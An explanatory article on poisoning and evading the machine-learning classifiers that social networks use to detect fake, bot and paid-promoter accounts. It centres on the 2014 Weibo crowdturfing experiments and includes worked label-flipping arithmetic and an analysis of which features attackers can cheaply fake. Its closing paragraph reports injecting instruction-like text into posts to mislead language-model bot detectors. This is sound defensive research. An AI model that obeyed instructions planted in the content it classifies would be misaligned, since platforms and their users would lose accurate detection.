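# Relabelled and invented accounts: poisoning the training data of social-media classifiers

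## How account classifiers learn, and where false data can enter

Social networks use classifiers, programs that sort accounts or posts into categories, to find fake accounts, automated accounts (bots), paid promoters and abusive posts. In training, an algorithm fits the classifier's decision rule to a large collection of past accounts, each with a label such as "fake" or "genuine", so that the rule reproduces the labels as closely as possible. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of that collection to make the trained classifier produce errors. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack, on a system that generated signatures for computer worms, to 2006. An attack on email spam filters followed in 2008.

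Social networks are exposed to the same problem because the people their classifiers are meant to catch also supply much of the data. Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026), filed under the EU's code of conduct on disinformation, says the company acted against 1.1 billion fake accounts on Facebook in the last quarter of 2025. It estimates that fakes still made up about 5% of daily active people then.

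### One account, from sign-up to retraining

An invented account might be three weeks old, have 40 followers, follow 900 accounts and include a link in most of its posts. Software first turns the account into a list of such measured properties, called features. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes the classifier that Facebook ran at the time against accounts its other defences had missed. The paper separates direct features, which depend on the account alone, from "deep" features, which summarise whatever is linked to it, such as the average age of its friends. The owner can change most direct features at will. One experimental spam model at Facebook came to rely mainly on whether an account posted links. It flagged almost everyone who did, and a spammer could have escaped it by putting the address into a picture. The deployed system therefore used more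 than 20,000 features, all of them deep.

The account also needs a label before it can serve as a training example. Facebook's reviewers looked at hundreds of signals per account and supplied the 240,000 most reliable labels in the training set. Because this is slow, a first stage of training used tens of millions of labels that were quicker to obtain but less reliable. Rule-based systems produced more than half of the "abusive" labels in this larger set, recognised waves of attack supplied about a tenth, and user reports supplied some of the rest. For examples of genuine users, Facebook sampled active accounts at random and left out those already on the abusive list. A fake account that nobody had noticed could therefore be labelled genuine and enter the training data without anyone reviewing it. When reviewers checked a sample of the first-stage labels, they confirmed between 90% and 95%.

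Researchers outside the companies depend on recruited annotators and public datasets. For *How Do Social Bots Participate in Misinformation Spread?* (2024), 315 annotators each received 1,000 accounts, with 20 accounts whose answers were known mixed in. Although 300 annotators got more than 80% of the known accounts right, agreement between annotators was only moderate. Hidden checks like these expose carelessness, but they are less effective against an annotator who answers the easy cases honestly and lies about a few others. They also cannot help where people cannot tell bots from humans, and *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (2020) reports that human labellers largely fail to spot the more sophisticated recent bots.

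Anyone who maintains a public dataset influences every classifier trained on it. In *TwiBot-22*, Feng, Tan and colleagues (2022) published a million labelled Twitter accounts. Five experts judged each of 1,000 accounts, and the team labelled the rest using hand-written rules and models trained on 800 of the expert labels. One wrong label among the 800 can therefore affect accounts that no expert saw. The automatic labels matched the remaining expert labels in 90.5% of cases. Language models are now also used to label data. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) surveys their use for writing and labelling examples of abuse, and cites evidence that some older models lean consistently towards "harmless" and others towards "abusive".

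The next step is training, for which studies of poisoned account data use a few standard methods. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an account's features. Ensembles such as random forests and boosted trees combine the results of many trees. A support vector machine places the boundary between the two classes so that the gap on either side is as wide as possible. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new account the majority label among the training records most similar to it.

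The finished classifier scores the invented account, and the platform restricts or removes the account if the score is above some threshold. The owner may appeal. Facebook had a reviewer decide the appeal and fed the decision back into the training data, so an owner who persuaded a reviewer also changed a label.

These classifiers become less accurate as fake accounts change. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how the Cresci-2017 dataset showed that the previous generation of detectors did much worse on bots designed to look human. Before the 2021 system, Facebook had seen attackers adapt to a new detector within hours. Platforms therefore retrain their classifiers on newer accounts and labels. Some detectors, such as Botometer, a public tool for checking Twitter accounts, have also combined machine learning with user feedback,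 which *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (2026) recommends as a way to refine models. Each round of retraining updates the classifier on current fakes but also gives false data another chance to enter, including fake accounts that earlier versions accepted as real.

### Poisoning, evasion and the question of who sets the label

Evasion means changing an account or post so that an already trained classifier misjudges it. If the owner of the invented account deletes its links and the existing classifier then accepts it, that is evasion, and the classifier does not change. Poisoning means changing the data from which the classifier learns. A poisoned classifier can accept the account with all its links in place, along with every other account like it, until someone cleans the data and retrains the classifier. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training sets, makes the same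 distinction and identifies poisoning's lasting effect as the main difference. Mimicry, giving a fake account feature values typical of real users, can be used for either evasion or poisoning.

An attacker can poison a collection of accounts in two ways. Relabelling changes the label on an existing record, for example from fake to genuine, and leaves the rest of the record unchanged. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) calls this label flipping and notes that the attacker may pick records at random or select them to increase the attack's effect. Crafted insertion adds invented records, often ones that resemble real users. NIST defines label flipping more broadly, to include new examples that arrive with a wrong label. The two methods need different numbers of records, so anyone comparing published results has to check which one each study used.

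Insertion can happen in two ways. In one, the attacker writes both the record and its label, as a dishonest annotator or someone with write access to a dataset could. In the other, the attacker controls only the account, and the defender's own labelling accepts it as genuine. The technical literature calls the second "clean-label" poisoning because the attacker never touches the label, even though the label is wrong. NIST calls this the realistic case when the attacker can't control the labelling. *A Survey of Attacks Against Twitter Spam Detectors in an Adversarial Environment* (Imam and Vassilakis, 2019) describes a hypothetical case in which a spammer posts messages that resemble ordinary ones and hopes that Twitter will collect them for its next training set.

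### Thirty-one relabelled records or sixty-one new ones

Suppose 100 training accounts have nearly the same features as the invented account, and that 80 are labelled "fake" and 20 "genuine". If the classifier gives any new account of this type the majority label, it will label the invented account "fake".

An attacker who can relabel fakes as genuine needs 31 changes to reverse that decision, which leaves 49 records labelled fake and 51 labelled genuine. An attacker who can only add records labelled genuine needs 61 of them, for a count of 80 against 81. Relabelling a record moves a vote from one side to the other, so it shrinks the gap of 60 by two, while adding a record shrinks it by one. With *f* fakes and *g* genuine accounts, the attacker must relabel more than (*f* − *g*)/2 records or add more than *f* − *g*. The same factor of two appears in formal guarantees. *Reducing Certified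 Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022) treats a swap as one deletion plus one insertion, and so finds that a median withstands about twice as many single insertions or deletions as swaps.

The poisoning rate is the share of training records that the attacker has changed or added. It makes the two attacks look more alike than the counts do. Relabelling changed 31 of 100 records, or 31%. The 61 inserted records make up 38% of the enlarged set of 161, though they equal 61% of the original set. Two studies can therefore both report "30% poisoning" even though the attacks required different amounts of work from the attacker.

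The two-to-one ratio does not always hold, however. A nearest-neighbour classifier that always uses exactly 100 records drops one whenever a closer one is added. An inserted record can therefore replace one labelled fake, which moves the gap by two, so 31 insertions may be enough. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2020) bases its guarantee on this worst case. Support vector machines and ensembles of trees do not divide accounts into separate groups. Records elsewhere in the data also affect the boundary, so a simple count does not predict the outcome.

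The example also assumes that the attacker changes only the labels of fakes. Had the 31 changes fallen at random on the 100 accounts, they would have hit about 25 fakes and 6 genuine accounts. About 61 accounts would then have been labelled fake and 39 genuine, and the decision would have stayed the same. This helps explain a result from Facebook's network. *Friend or Faux* (2020) reports that when up to 30% of the training labels were flipped at random, the detector still reached an AUC above 0.80 on new users who had sent more than 20 friend requests. (AUC is the chance that a randomly picked fake gets a more suspicious score than a randomly picked genuine account; guessing gives 0.5.) The result suggests that the detector can tolerate honest mistakes, but it is little evidence of how the detector would perform against someone who chooses which labels to change.

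The difficulty of poisoning also depends on how each false record gets into the training data. Relabelling thirty-one records requires access to the labels, which few people have, while anyone can open accounts but cannot make the defender use them. Xu and colleagues argue that this second obstacle makes poisoning impractical. They say their labelled data covered less than 2% of Facebook's accounts, so an attacker would have to create thousands of accounts for some to land in the sample of genuine users, and tens of thousands for some to reach the human-labelled stage. Operations of that size, they argue, attract notice. They did not test this argument by experiment. Their own list of datasets also includes 260 million presumed-genuine accounts, which is closer to 10% of Facebook's users at the time than 2%, so the sampling protected the system less than they suggest. The total size of the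 training set is also not the only factor, because an attacker has to overturn the local majority, which may rest on few records where an account type is rare.

### Measuring the damage

A false positive is a genuine account classified as fake, and a false negative is a fake account classified as genuine. Accuracy is the share of all accounts that the classifier classifies correctly, so both kinds of error count equally.

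When fakes are rare, accuracy is a nearly useless measure of a classifier. At the 5% rate Meta estimated for late 2025, 500 of every 10,000 accounts would be fake. A program that calls every account genuine would be 95% accurate and find none of them. A classifier that catches 450 of the fakes but wrongly flags 5% of the 9,500 genuine users, or 475 people, would be slightly less accurate, at 94.75%. If poisoning then halves the number of fakes it catches to 225, the share it misses rises from 10% to 55%, but its accuracy falls by only a little more than two percentage points.

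Recall is the share of fakes that the classifier catches, here 90% before the attack. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that really are fake, here 450 out of 925, or just under half. Platforms with few fakes per genuine user therefore worry a lot about precision. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its enforcement at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, though these figures cover all enforcement, not only fake accounts. Meta (2026) also told a UK parliamentary committee that its automated systems found 99.9% of the fake accounts it acted on in late 2025 before any user reported them. This figure should not be read as recall, because it leaves out the fakes Meta missed.

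All these measures require a test set, a batch of labelled accounts kept out of training, and after a poisoning attack that set has to be clean. In the group of 100, once the attacker has relabelled 31 fakes, the misled classifier calls every account genuine. It is right about only 20 accounts according to the true labels, but the corrupted labels give it a score of 51 and would give the original, sound classifier only 49. A team that took its test set from the poisoned data would therefore conclude that the new version was an improvement. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) accordingly measured all damage on test data from the same source as the clean training data.

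Even a clean dataset like TwiBot-22 has some wrong labels before any attack. Labelling practice alone can also shift a measurement. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. A clean test set can also be too easy. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and Raghavan, 2023) found that shallow decision trees using a few features came close to the best published scores on most public Twitter bot datasets, and that classifiers trained on some of these datasets did poorly on others. High scores at the start of a poisoning experiment may therefore partly reflect how the researchers collected their accounts.

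Finally, some attackers want general damage, a classifier so unreliable that its owner has to switch it off. The 2008 attack on spam filters was of this type. The attackers' emails were correctly labelled as spam, but they contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, so the filter began to block legitimate mail. Other attackers want errors only on chosen accounts. NIST notes that general damage usually shows up in routine monitoring, because the standard measures drop, and that targeted attacks are notoriously hard to defend against. In the example of 10,000 accounts, an attacker who needs 20 particular fakes to pass would lower accuracy from 94.75% to 94.55%. To detect this, a tester has to score the chosen accounts, or very similar ones, separately from the rest.

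## Weibo, 2014: ordinary users added to the list of paid promoters

Crowdturfing means paying many people to promote or spam through their own or fake accounts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Man vs. Machine*, built detectors for such accounts on Sina Weibo, a Chinese network similar to Twitter that had more than 500 million users at the time. They then simulated an attack by the websites that organise the work. In the main version, a site adds ordinary Weibo users to its public list of paid workers, so a defender who trains a detector on that list is using real accounts, some of them falsely labelled.

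### A training set in the adversary's hands

*Serf and Turf* (Wang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) had already described how the trade worked. A customer pays a site to run a campaign, and the site splits it into small tasks, such as reposting an advertisement. Workers submit a link or screenshot as evidence that they did a task, and the site pays those whose work the customer accepts. The two largest sites, Zhubajie and Sandaha, published their complete campaign histories. Each entry gave the worker's username and ID, the time, the evidence and whether the customer had accepted it. Neither site tried to stop anyone from copying these pages.

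This was an unusually good source of labels for a defender. Human annotators have to guess whether an account is for hire, but here the employer had recorded it. The employer could also have falsified the record. The sites had a reason to interfere too, since they kept 20% of what customers spent, which came to about $595,000 on Zhubajie by September 2011, and a working detector would have left them with fewer workers.

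Wang and colleagues never let the false names outnumber the genuine ones, because they saw two limits on the attack. False names make it harder for a site's own customers to find qualified workers, and a defender can collect names from several sites. The simulation assumes that the defender doesn't use two other defences. A defender could pose as a customer, offer tasks and note which accounts carried them out, which would produce labels that don't come from the site. A defender could also search each account's posts for the campaign's message, a simpler check that many false names would probably fail. The researchers could have done this themselves, since they had downloaded up to 2,000 recent posts from each account.

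The sites began to restrict access to their records. In 2013 Wang, Wang and colleagues reported in *Characterizing and Detecting Malicious Crowdsourcing* that several sites revealed the details of some new jobs only to workers who accepted them. By the end of that year Zhubajie was showing its transaction records only to verified, active participants. None of these papers reports a site that planted false names.

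### The accounts and the detectors

By March 2013 the team had extracted 34,505 Weibo accounts from about three years of campaign records. Weibo had already blocked 5,558 of them, which left 28,947 for the study. The detectors therefore learned only from paid accounts that Weibo had not yet blocked.

For comparison, the researchers started from 100 randomly chosen users and followed their connections until they had 723,000 accounts. They kept the 371,588 that had at least 50 followers and 10 posts and did not appear in the crowdturfing sites' records, and called these users "active". Some of them may still have been paid promoters who worked through other sites.

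Each account was represented by 35 features. The workers' profiles looked ordinary, and more than three quarters of their accounts were over a year old. Their conversations made them easier to distinguish from normal users. For 80% of the workers, fewer than a fifth of their posts drew any comment, whereas 70% of normal users had comments on more than a fifth of theirs.

The poisoning tests used a random forest of 20 trees, a single decision tree, and two support vector machines, radial and polynomial, which draw differently shaped curved boundaries. A false positive is an ordinary user flagged as a paid promoter. On clean data, the forest was about 95% accurate and the polynomial support vector machine about 90%. "Professionals", workers who had completed more than 100 tasks, were easier to detect. They made up 8.9% of the workers but did 90% of the work. The forest was 99% accurate when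 tested on professionals and an equal number of ordinary users.

### Random ordinary users in the paid class

For each test, the researchers trained the classifiers on 14,000 accounts labelled normal and 14,000 labelled paid. The normal class contained only active users, and the paid class included some randomly chosen active users under a false label. The test set had 28,000 other accounts, half of them paid, all with their original labels. The researchers ran every setting ten times with new random draws and averaged the results.

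The study measures the amount of poison as the ratio of false to genuine accounts within the paid class. At a ratio of 0.1, there is one false account for every ten genuine ones, so about 1,270 of the 14,000 accounts in the class are false. That is 9% of the paid class and a poisoning rate of 4.5% across all 28,000 training records. At a ratio of 1, the highest in the study, 7,000 accounts are false and the poisoning rate is 25%.

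| Classifier | False positives, clean data | False negatives, clean data | Rise in false positives as the ratio nears 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 6.2% | 3.4% | more than 10 points |
| Single decision tree | 6.7% | 6.8% | more than 10 points |
| Support vector machine, radial | 7.7% | 10.1% | no figure stated; described as more resilient than the trees |
| Support vector machine, polynomial | 7.9% | 12.1% | less than 5 points |

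False negatives rose by less than two points, so the attack hardly helped paid promoters escape detection. Instead, it caused more ordinary users to be wrongly flagged, which made the classifier less useful to the defender. Lecture slides by Zhao, Ur and Cash (2018), *Adversarial Deep Learning*, describe the attacker's goal as a "useless classifier". If 500 of every 10,000 accounts were paid promoters, the forest trained on clean data would catch 483 of them and wrongly flag 589 ordinary users, for a precision of 45%. A ten-point rise in the false positive rate would increase the number of wrongly flagged users to 1,539 and cut precision to about 24%. A platform that suspended accounts on this basis would suspend about three ordinary users for every promoter.

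Even so, the damage is small for a class that is half false, partly because of the design. Suppose a share *w* of workers and a share *d* of ordinary users have some combination of features. With two clean classes of equal size, the best decision for that combination is "paid" whenever *w* is greater than *d*. If random ordinary users then make up a fraction *a* of the paid class, the share with the combination becomes (1 − *a*)*w* + *ad* in the paid class and stays *d* in the normal class. The first is larger than the second exactly when *w* is greater than *d*, so the best decision stays the same for every combination, as long as some genuine workers remain in the paid class.

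Random poison of this kind does harm by making the right boundary harder to find in a limited sample. At a ratio of 1, the training data contain 21,000 ordinary users, a third of whom are labelled "paid". The false label has a 26% chance of being in the majority among three ordinary users picked at random, but a chance below 6% among 21. The single decision tree could form groups of as few as two accounts, so it could easily fit these chance majorities. A support vector machine is less prone to this because it draws one boundary through all the data. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their finding that the single tree's results varied widely from one random draw to the next.

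The calculation also depends on keeping the classes equal in size. If a defender had added 14,000 ordinary users to 14,000 genuine workers and left the normal class at 14,000, an ordinary user's features would have been at least as common under the label "paid" as under "normal". A classifier fitted to those counts would have flagged almost everyone. Drawing equal numbers from the two classes therefore defends against random injection, although the researchers did not present it as a defence.

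### Users chosen for a single feature

An attacker who chooses the ordinary users carefully can shift the classifiers' decision boundary. In one test, Wang and colleagues added to the paid class only ordinary users who had received comments on more than half of their posts. Since paid workers rarely get comments, this taught the classifiers to treat a trait of ordinary users as evidence of paid promotion. In another test, they added only ordinary users with fewer than 150 followers. Both choices produced more false positives than adding random users did, and in the worst cases the error rate rose by more than 20 percentage points. The support vector machines again held up better than the trees, and the single tree was again erratic.

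The counting argument from the random attack shows why selection is so effective. Suppose a type of user makes up a fifth of ordinary users and is almost absent among workers. The normal class then holds about 2,800 examples of it. An attacker can outnumber them by filling just over 2,800 places in the paid class with users of this type, which takes a ratio of only about 0.25. In general, the false examples outnumber the normal ones once their share of the paid class exceeds the type's share of ordinary users. At a ratio of 0.1, the attacker can reverse the classification of any type that makes up less than about 9% of ordinary users, and at a ratio of 1, any type that makes up less than half.

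The errors also fall on one recognisable group, such as popular users or those with few followers, so the overall false positive rate understates the harm to that group.

### Paid accounts in the normal class

The researchers also reversed the random attack by putting paid accounts into the class of normal users. False negatives rose for all four classifiers because they learned to treat some paid behaviour as ordinary. The random forest ended with the fewest false negatives. The paper plots these rates but doesn't state them in its text, so the size of each rise is less clear than in the attack on the paid class.

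A crowdturfing site would prefer this attack because it protects the workers. It is also much harder to carry out, since the site doesn't keep the list of normal users, which the defender draws from the whole platform. In a random sample of 14,000 from 500 million accounts, the 28,947 known workers would on average contribute less than one account between them. About 45 million of the 500 million would have to be paid accounts for the sample to include 1,270 of them. An administrator can place the same number of false records in the paid class just by editing a web page. Xu and colleagues later relied on the same reasoning at Facebook.

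The protection is weaker when the sample is not truly random. The Weibo team found users by following connections between them, which favoured well-connected accounts, and then kept only accounts that were reasonably active. They also removed known workers by checking names against the crowdturfing sites' own records, so a site could have defeated this step by leaving its workers out of those records. The team also had a stricter set of 71,890 users who had proved their identity to Weibo with a phone number or national ID. Such users are legally answerable for what they post, which makes planting false ones risky. But many were public figures and therefore not typical of the people a detector has to judge.

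### Whether a closer fit is more fragile

Wang and colleagues concluded from their experiments that the more accurately a classifier fits its training data, the more vulnerable it is to attack, especially if the data describe a small and uniform group. They made an exception for random forests, which they thought could be both accurate and robust because many trees can describe many types of worker.

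The attack on the paid class supports the rule but not the exception. The single tree was more accurate than either support vector machine on clean data and lost more under attack. The random forest was the most accurate, and its false positives also rose by more than ten points. Its good result in the attack on the normal class is weak evidence of robustness, because it already had the fewest false negatives before the attack, 3.4% against 12.1% for the polynomial support vector machine.

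A defender might still prefer the forest because it would miss fewer workers. When half the accounts labelled as paid are really ordinary users, the forest would miss little more than 5% of workers, compared with at least 12% for the polynomial support vector machine. But the forest would also flag more than 16% of ordinary users, compared with fewer than 13% for the support vector machine. The better choice depends on whether the platform suspends flagged accounts automatically, which makes false positives more harmful, or has a reviewer check them first.

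The researchers' other evidence is that attacks had a larger relative effect on the detectors for professional workers, which were more accurate to begin with. But relative effects make an accurate detector look more fragile. If an attack adds 2.4 points to the forest's false positive rate for professionals, the rate triples from 1.2% to 3.6%. Adding 2.4 points to its 6.2% rate for all workers would raise that rate by only about 40%, though the same number of additional ordinary users would be flagged. The team also ran each algorithm at a single setting, so any difference in how closely the classifiers fit the data was also a difference in algorithm. In their evasion tests, the ranking of trees and support vector machines changed with the attacker's strategy.

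Gang Wang's dissertation, *Combating Attacks and Abuse in Large Online Communities* (Wang, 2016), repeats the experiments' results and conclusion without new tests. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved that a classifier with a straight boundary can resist poisoning when the two classes are far apart, each class varies little and the attacker has only a small range of possible records to insert. Professional workers are a uniform group and easy to tell from ordinary users, so the first two conditions suggest that a classifier trained to detect them should be harder to poison, but the Weibo team concluded the opposite. However, the proof concerns idealised bell-shaped data, and the attacker on Weibo could choose from a very wide range of real users.

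*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusager, 2026) provides more direct evidence against a general law that more accurate classifiers are more fragile. Khan and Abusager gave 5%, 10% or 20% of the training records a random wrong label in two collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. The random forest was the most accurate classifier on clean data and also the most robust, losing at most 0.75 points of accuracy. A support vector machine with a straight boundary was the least accurate and lost between 2.75 and 6.6 points. These results are only weak evidence about Weibo, because the images fell into ten classes, so the wrong labels were spread over nine alternatives and rarely formed a local majority. Weibo had two classes, and every false label marked an ordinary user as a paid promoter.

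Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, study a setting closer to Weibo's, with two classes and tables of measured features. They cite earlier findings that forests resist poisoning better than other models, but when they flipped 25% of the labels at random, a single forest still lost about 8 points of accuracy on spam email and 11 on Android malware. They then divided the training records among 21 forests and had these vote. On clean data, the 21 forests were less accurate than the single forest, at 97.1% against 98.8% on malware and 90.1% against 94.9% on spam. With 25% of the labels flipped, they were more accurate, at 96.9% against 87.7% on malware and 91.3% against 86.8% on spam.

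This comparison keeps the algorithm and the data the same, which the Weibo experiments did not. It supports a narrower version of the 2014 claim, that a defender can give up some accuracy on clean data to lose less on poisoned data. The gain may come partly from the vote among the 21 forests, as well as from the looser fit of each one. The label flips were random and went in both directions, so the result does not show how well this method would work against an attacker who concentrates the false labels on one type of user, as in the targeted Weibo tests.

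## Which account features must be faked, and what each costs

The false records injected into the Weibo training data were real people's accounts, so the attacker did not have to fake any behaviour. But an attacker who opens new accounts and hopes that the defender will label them genuine must make each one resemble a real user in the features the defender measures, as must a paid promoter who wants to get past a detector that has already been trained. Wang and colleagues therefore also examined which features distinguished Weibo's paid workers from ordinary users, and how many of those features a worker would have to change.

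### What gave the paid accounts away

The study's 35 features fall into five groups: nine about the profile, eight about interactions with other users, five about the software used for posting, twelve about bursts of posts and one about the regularity of their timing.

On their own, the profile features did little to distinguish paid accounts from ordinary ones. Spam detectors of the time often looked for accounts that followed many people but had few followers, because spammers tend to follow strangers in the hope that some will follow back. Most paid workers, however, were followed by more accounts than they followed, and people followed them back about as often as they did ordinary users. Posts per day and the share of posts with links or mentions did not help much either. This is partly because crowdturfing sites accepted only workers with a minimum number of followers and posts, and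 customers often asked for established accounts with real friends.

Interactions were much more revealing, as 66% of workers had exchanged comments with at most one other person. They logged on to complete tasks and talked little with others.

Workers also used different posting software from normal users. Only 10% of their posts came from mobile apps, compared with 36% to 46% for normal users, because workers needed a web browser to collect tasks and payment. Workers also made more use of tools that automatically posted harmless material, such as popular topics, to disguise the paid posts.

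Workers were more likely to send several posts less than a minute apart, sometimes ten or more in a row. The gaps between their posts were also more regular, as measured by entropy, which is lower when the gaps are more predictable.

### Passing a finished detector

To simulate evasion, Wang and colleagues trained detectors on half of the accounts. For workers in the other half, they replaced selected feature values with the median for normal users. They first looked for the smallest set of changes that would let each worker evade detection. One change was enough for 20% to 50% of workers, depending on the classifier, and five were enough for 99%. When all workers had to change the same features, as they might if a site gave everyone the same instructions, it took 15 changes for 99% to evade detection.

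These figures assume an attacker who can try every combination against the trained detector. The researchers thought this unrealistic, because an outsider would have to set up millions of profiles and wait to see which Weibo banned. A worker without such access could compare an account with those of normal users and change the features that differed most. With 15 changes, up to 98% of workers evaded the polynomial support vector machine, compared with fewer than 40% when the 15 features were chosen at random. This strategy worked less well against the tree-based detectors. Detectors trained only on professional workers were easier to evade, because those workers behaved so distinctively that a small shift towards ordinary behaviour was enough to get them classified as normal.

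A random sample of 0.1% of active users, about 370 accounts, was enough to estimate ordinary users' medians well, and even large errors in those estimates had only a minor effect on evasion. Keeping the detector's rules secret therefore protected it more than hiding those statistics would have.

The simulation changed each feature independently. On a real account, deleting one post with a link changes several features at once, so some combinations of values that would evade a detector are ones no account could have. In *AdverSPAM*, Concone, Gaglio and colleagues developed an evasion method that keeps related features consistent. They tested it on 19 features of Twitter accounts and 12 classifiers. On average, 97% to 98% of the altered spammers passed as genuine, so the need for consistency gave the detectors little protection.

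That result concerns feature values, which someone would still have to produce on a real account. In one example, the method lowers an account's link ratio from 0.50 to 0.44. If this ratio is the share of posts that contain a link, an account with 1,000 posts would need 137 more without links. The same example lowers a reputation score based on the account's followers from 0.75 to 0.20, which the owner cannot do just by posting.

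### Copying the typical value or the whole distribution

Copying the median works for evasion because the detector does not change. The detector learned its boundary from workers' old behaviour, and the median usually lies well inside the region that the detector classifies as normal.

A detector retrained on accounts that copy the same value can use that value to identify them. Suppose that 14,000 paid workers all move to a narrow band around the median share of posts with comments, and that 4% of 14,000 ordinary users, or 560 people, also fall within it. In the new training data, 96% of the accounts in the band would be paid. A detector that flagged the whole band would catch every worker but also wrongly flag 4% of ordinary users.

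To make a feature useless for training, a site must match the share of workers with each value to the share of ordinary users with that value, including unusual values. Matching one feature at a time may still leave combinations that few real users have, such as a large following with no conversations.

Wang and colleagues simulated a site that changes its workers' behaviour in this way, for example by imposing delays between tasks. They gave the workers' features the same distribution as those of normal users in both the training and the test data. They altered all the features of a group together to limit odd combinations. Changing the training data in this way is poisoning even though every label remains correct.

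Altering one group of features at a time had a mild effect. Altering the interaction features raised the single decision tree's error by about four percentage points, the largest increase. The researchers then altered the three groups that they considered easy to change: posting software, bursts and regularity.

| Classifier | False positives, before and after | False negatives, before and after |
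|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 6.2%, 5.8% | 3.4%, 4.2% |
| Single decision tree | 6.7%, 8.3% | 6.8%, 8.5% |
| Support vector machine, radial | 7.7%, 8.6% | 10.1%, 13.2% |
| Support vector machine, polynomial | 7.9%, 7.7% | 12.1%, 15.2% |

These three groups contain 18 of the 35 features, but the forest's average error rose only from 4.8% to 5.0%. The profile and interaction features must therefore have provided most of its accuracy. This is good evidence for combining several kinds of feature, even when some are weak alone.

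Injecting selected ordinary users raised error rates by more than 20 points. The researchers suggest that injection did more damage than altered behaviour because it made the training data inconsistent with the test data, whereas altered behaviour affected both in the same way. Injection can supply false information about how the classes differ, rather than just removing information as altered behaviour does. But altering behaviour has an advantage for the site because it actually makes the workers harder to recognise, and a defender cannot repair the damage by correcting labels that are already accurate.

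### Who can change each feature

How hard a feature is to fake depends on who controls it. A crowdturfing site could space out tasks to remove bursts and regular patterns of activity, and it could give its workers a mobile app or a tool that disguises their posting software. Profile features are harder to change because the work depends on some of them, such as the followers a promoter needs to reach an audience. A site could reject workers with suspicious profiles, but it would then have fewer workers to offer its customers.

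Interactions were the hardest feature to imitate, because a site can control when its workers post but not whether other users reply. Workers did not use their accounts for ordinary social life, so other people had little reason to respond to them.

Concone and colleagues, by contrast, regard timing as very hard to alter because it means changing an account's habits. The two assessments concern different attackers. A site that hands out tasks can change the timing of thousands of accounts with one rule, while a person running a single account has to behave differently every day. Content features also change slowly on an old account, since each new post is a small part of a long history.

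### Few likes on Twitter

The features that best identify bots are not always hard to fake. In *Analysis of the Impact of Poisoned Data within Twitter Classification Models*, Price (2019) ranked ten features in the Cresci-2017 collection of Twitter accounts, once by how much bots and genuine users differed on each feature and once by how much worse a classifier became without it. Price then averaged each feature's two ranks for each of three types of bot.

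| Type of bot | Three most important features | Rank of follower count out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Social bots, which imitate people | Account settings, likes given, time zone | 10 |
| Fake followers, sold to make customers look popular | Likes given, accounts followed, number of posts | 10 |
| Spambots | Likes given, number of posts, interface language | 8 |

"Account settings" combines four yes-or-no items, including whether the account shares its location and whether Twitter has verified it. All three types of bot had given few likes. A simple decision tree classified most accounts with fewer than four likes as social bots. Fake followers had given fewer than three likes for every 100 accounts they followed, and spambots had given less than one like for every 1,100 posts.

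An account's owner can give likes at any time without anyone's cooperation, so a bot operator who knew about this pattern could easily remove it. The pattern may also reflect how the researchers collected the data, a problem that Hays and colleagues found in most public bot datasets. The collectors contacted the owners of the genuine accounts to confirm that they were human, which probably favoured people who used Twitter actively.

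Even so, no single feature was essential. The social-bot detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.945 without likes and 0.964 without follower counts, the least useful feature. When Price added copies of accounts to the training data and raised the like counts of the bots among them, only one of nine models lost noticeable accuracy. The copies were still correctly labelled, so the result agrees with the mild effect of altered behaviour on Weibo.

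The ranking also varies between datasets. *Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) found that account age was the most important feature in a different collection of 2,432 Twitter accounts, with the number of accounts followed second. Defenders cannot assume that a feature that is expensive to fake will be the most informative in their own data.

### What language models have changed

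In 2014, a paid worker or a simple program had to write each post. A language model can now write or rewrite posts at almost no cost, so an account's posts are a weaker sign of who runs it. Katyal compared 12 features of the text with 24 features of the account's history and profile. A random forest using only the text features had an AUC of 0.830, where 0.5 is chance. Using only the history and profile features raised the AUC to 0.977, and using both sets raised it to 0.981.

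Katyal then simulated rewriting by removing signs of spam, such as too many links or hashtags. The text detector's AUC on the accounts held back for testing fell from 0.842 to 0.785. When Katyal replaced the text features with values drawn from human accounts, the AUC fell to 0.466, slightly worse than guessing. Rewriting with an actual language model should lower the AUC to somewhere between these two results, though the study did not use one. The detector based on history and profiles necessarily stayed at 0.981, because none of its features used the text of posts.

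The high score for account history should also be treated with some caution. The data date from 2017 and 2018, and 46% of the human accounts had a verified badge, compared with 1% of the bots. At the time, Twitter gave these badges mainly to public figures, whereas users have been able to buy them since late 2022. The human accounts also gained an average of 741 followers a day. Telling celebrities from bots is easier than telling unknown people from bots, and an attacker would normally try to resemble unknown people.

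Attackers can also target detectors built on language models. In *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, Orenstein and Birman (2026) gave three small open models the profile data and posts of 2,000 Twitter users, half of them bots. They tested two attacks, rewriting a bot's posts to sound more human and inserting text that the model could mistake for instructions. *Poster*, a short summary of the same experiments, reports that rewriting reduced one model's accuracy by about 35% and another's by about 10%. The inserted instructions reduced the accuracy of both by up to 48%, which would leave them less accurate than random guessing. The third model's accuracy was close to chance even before the attacks.

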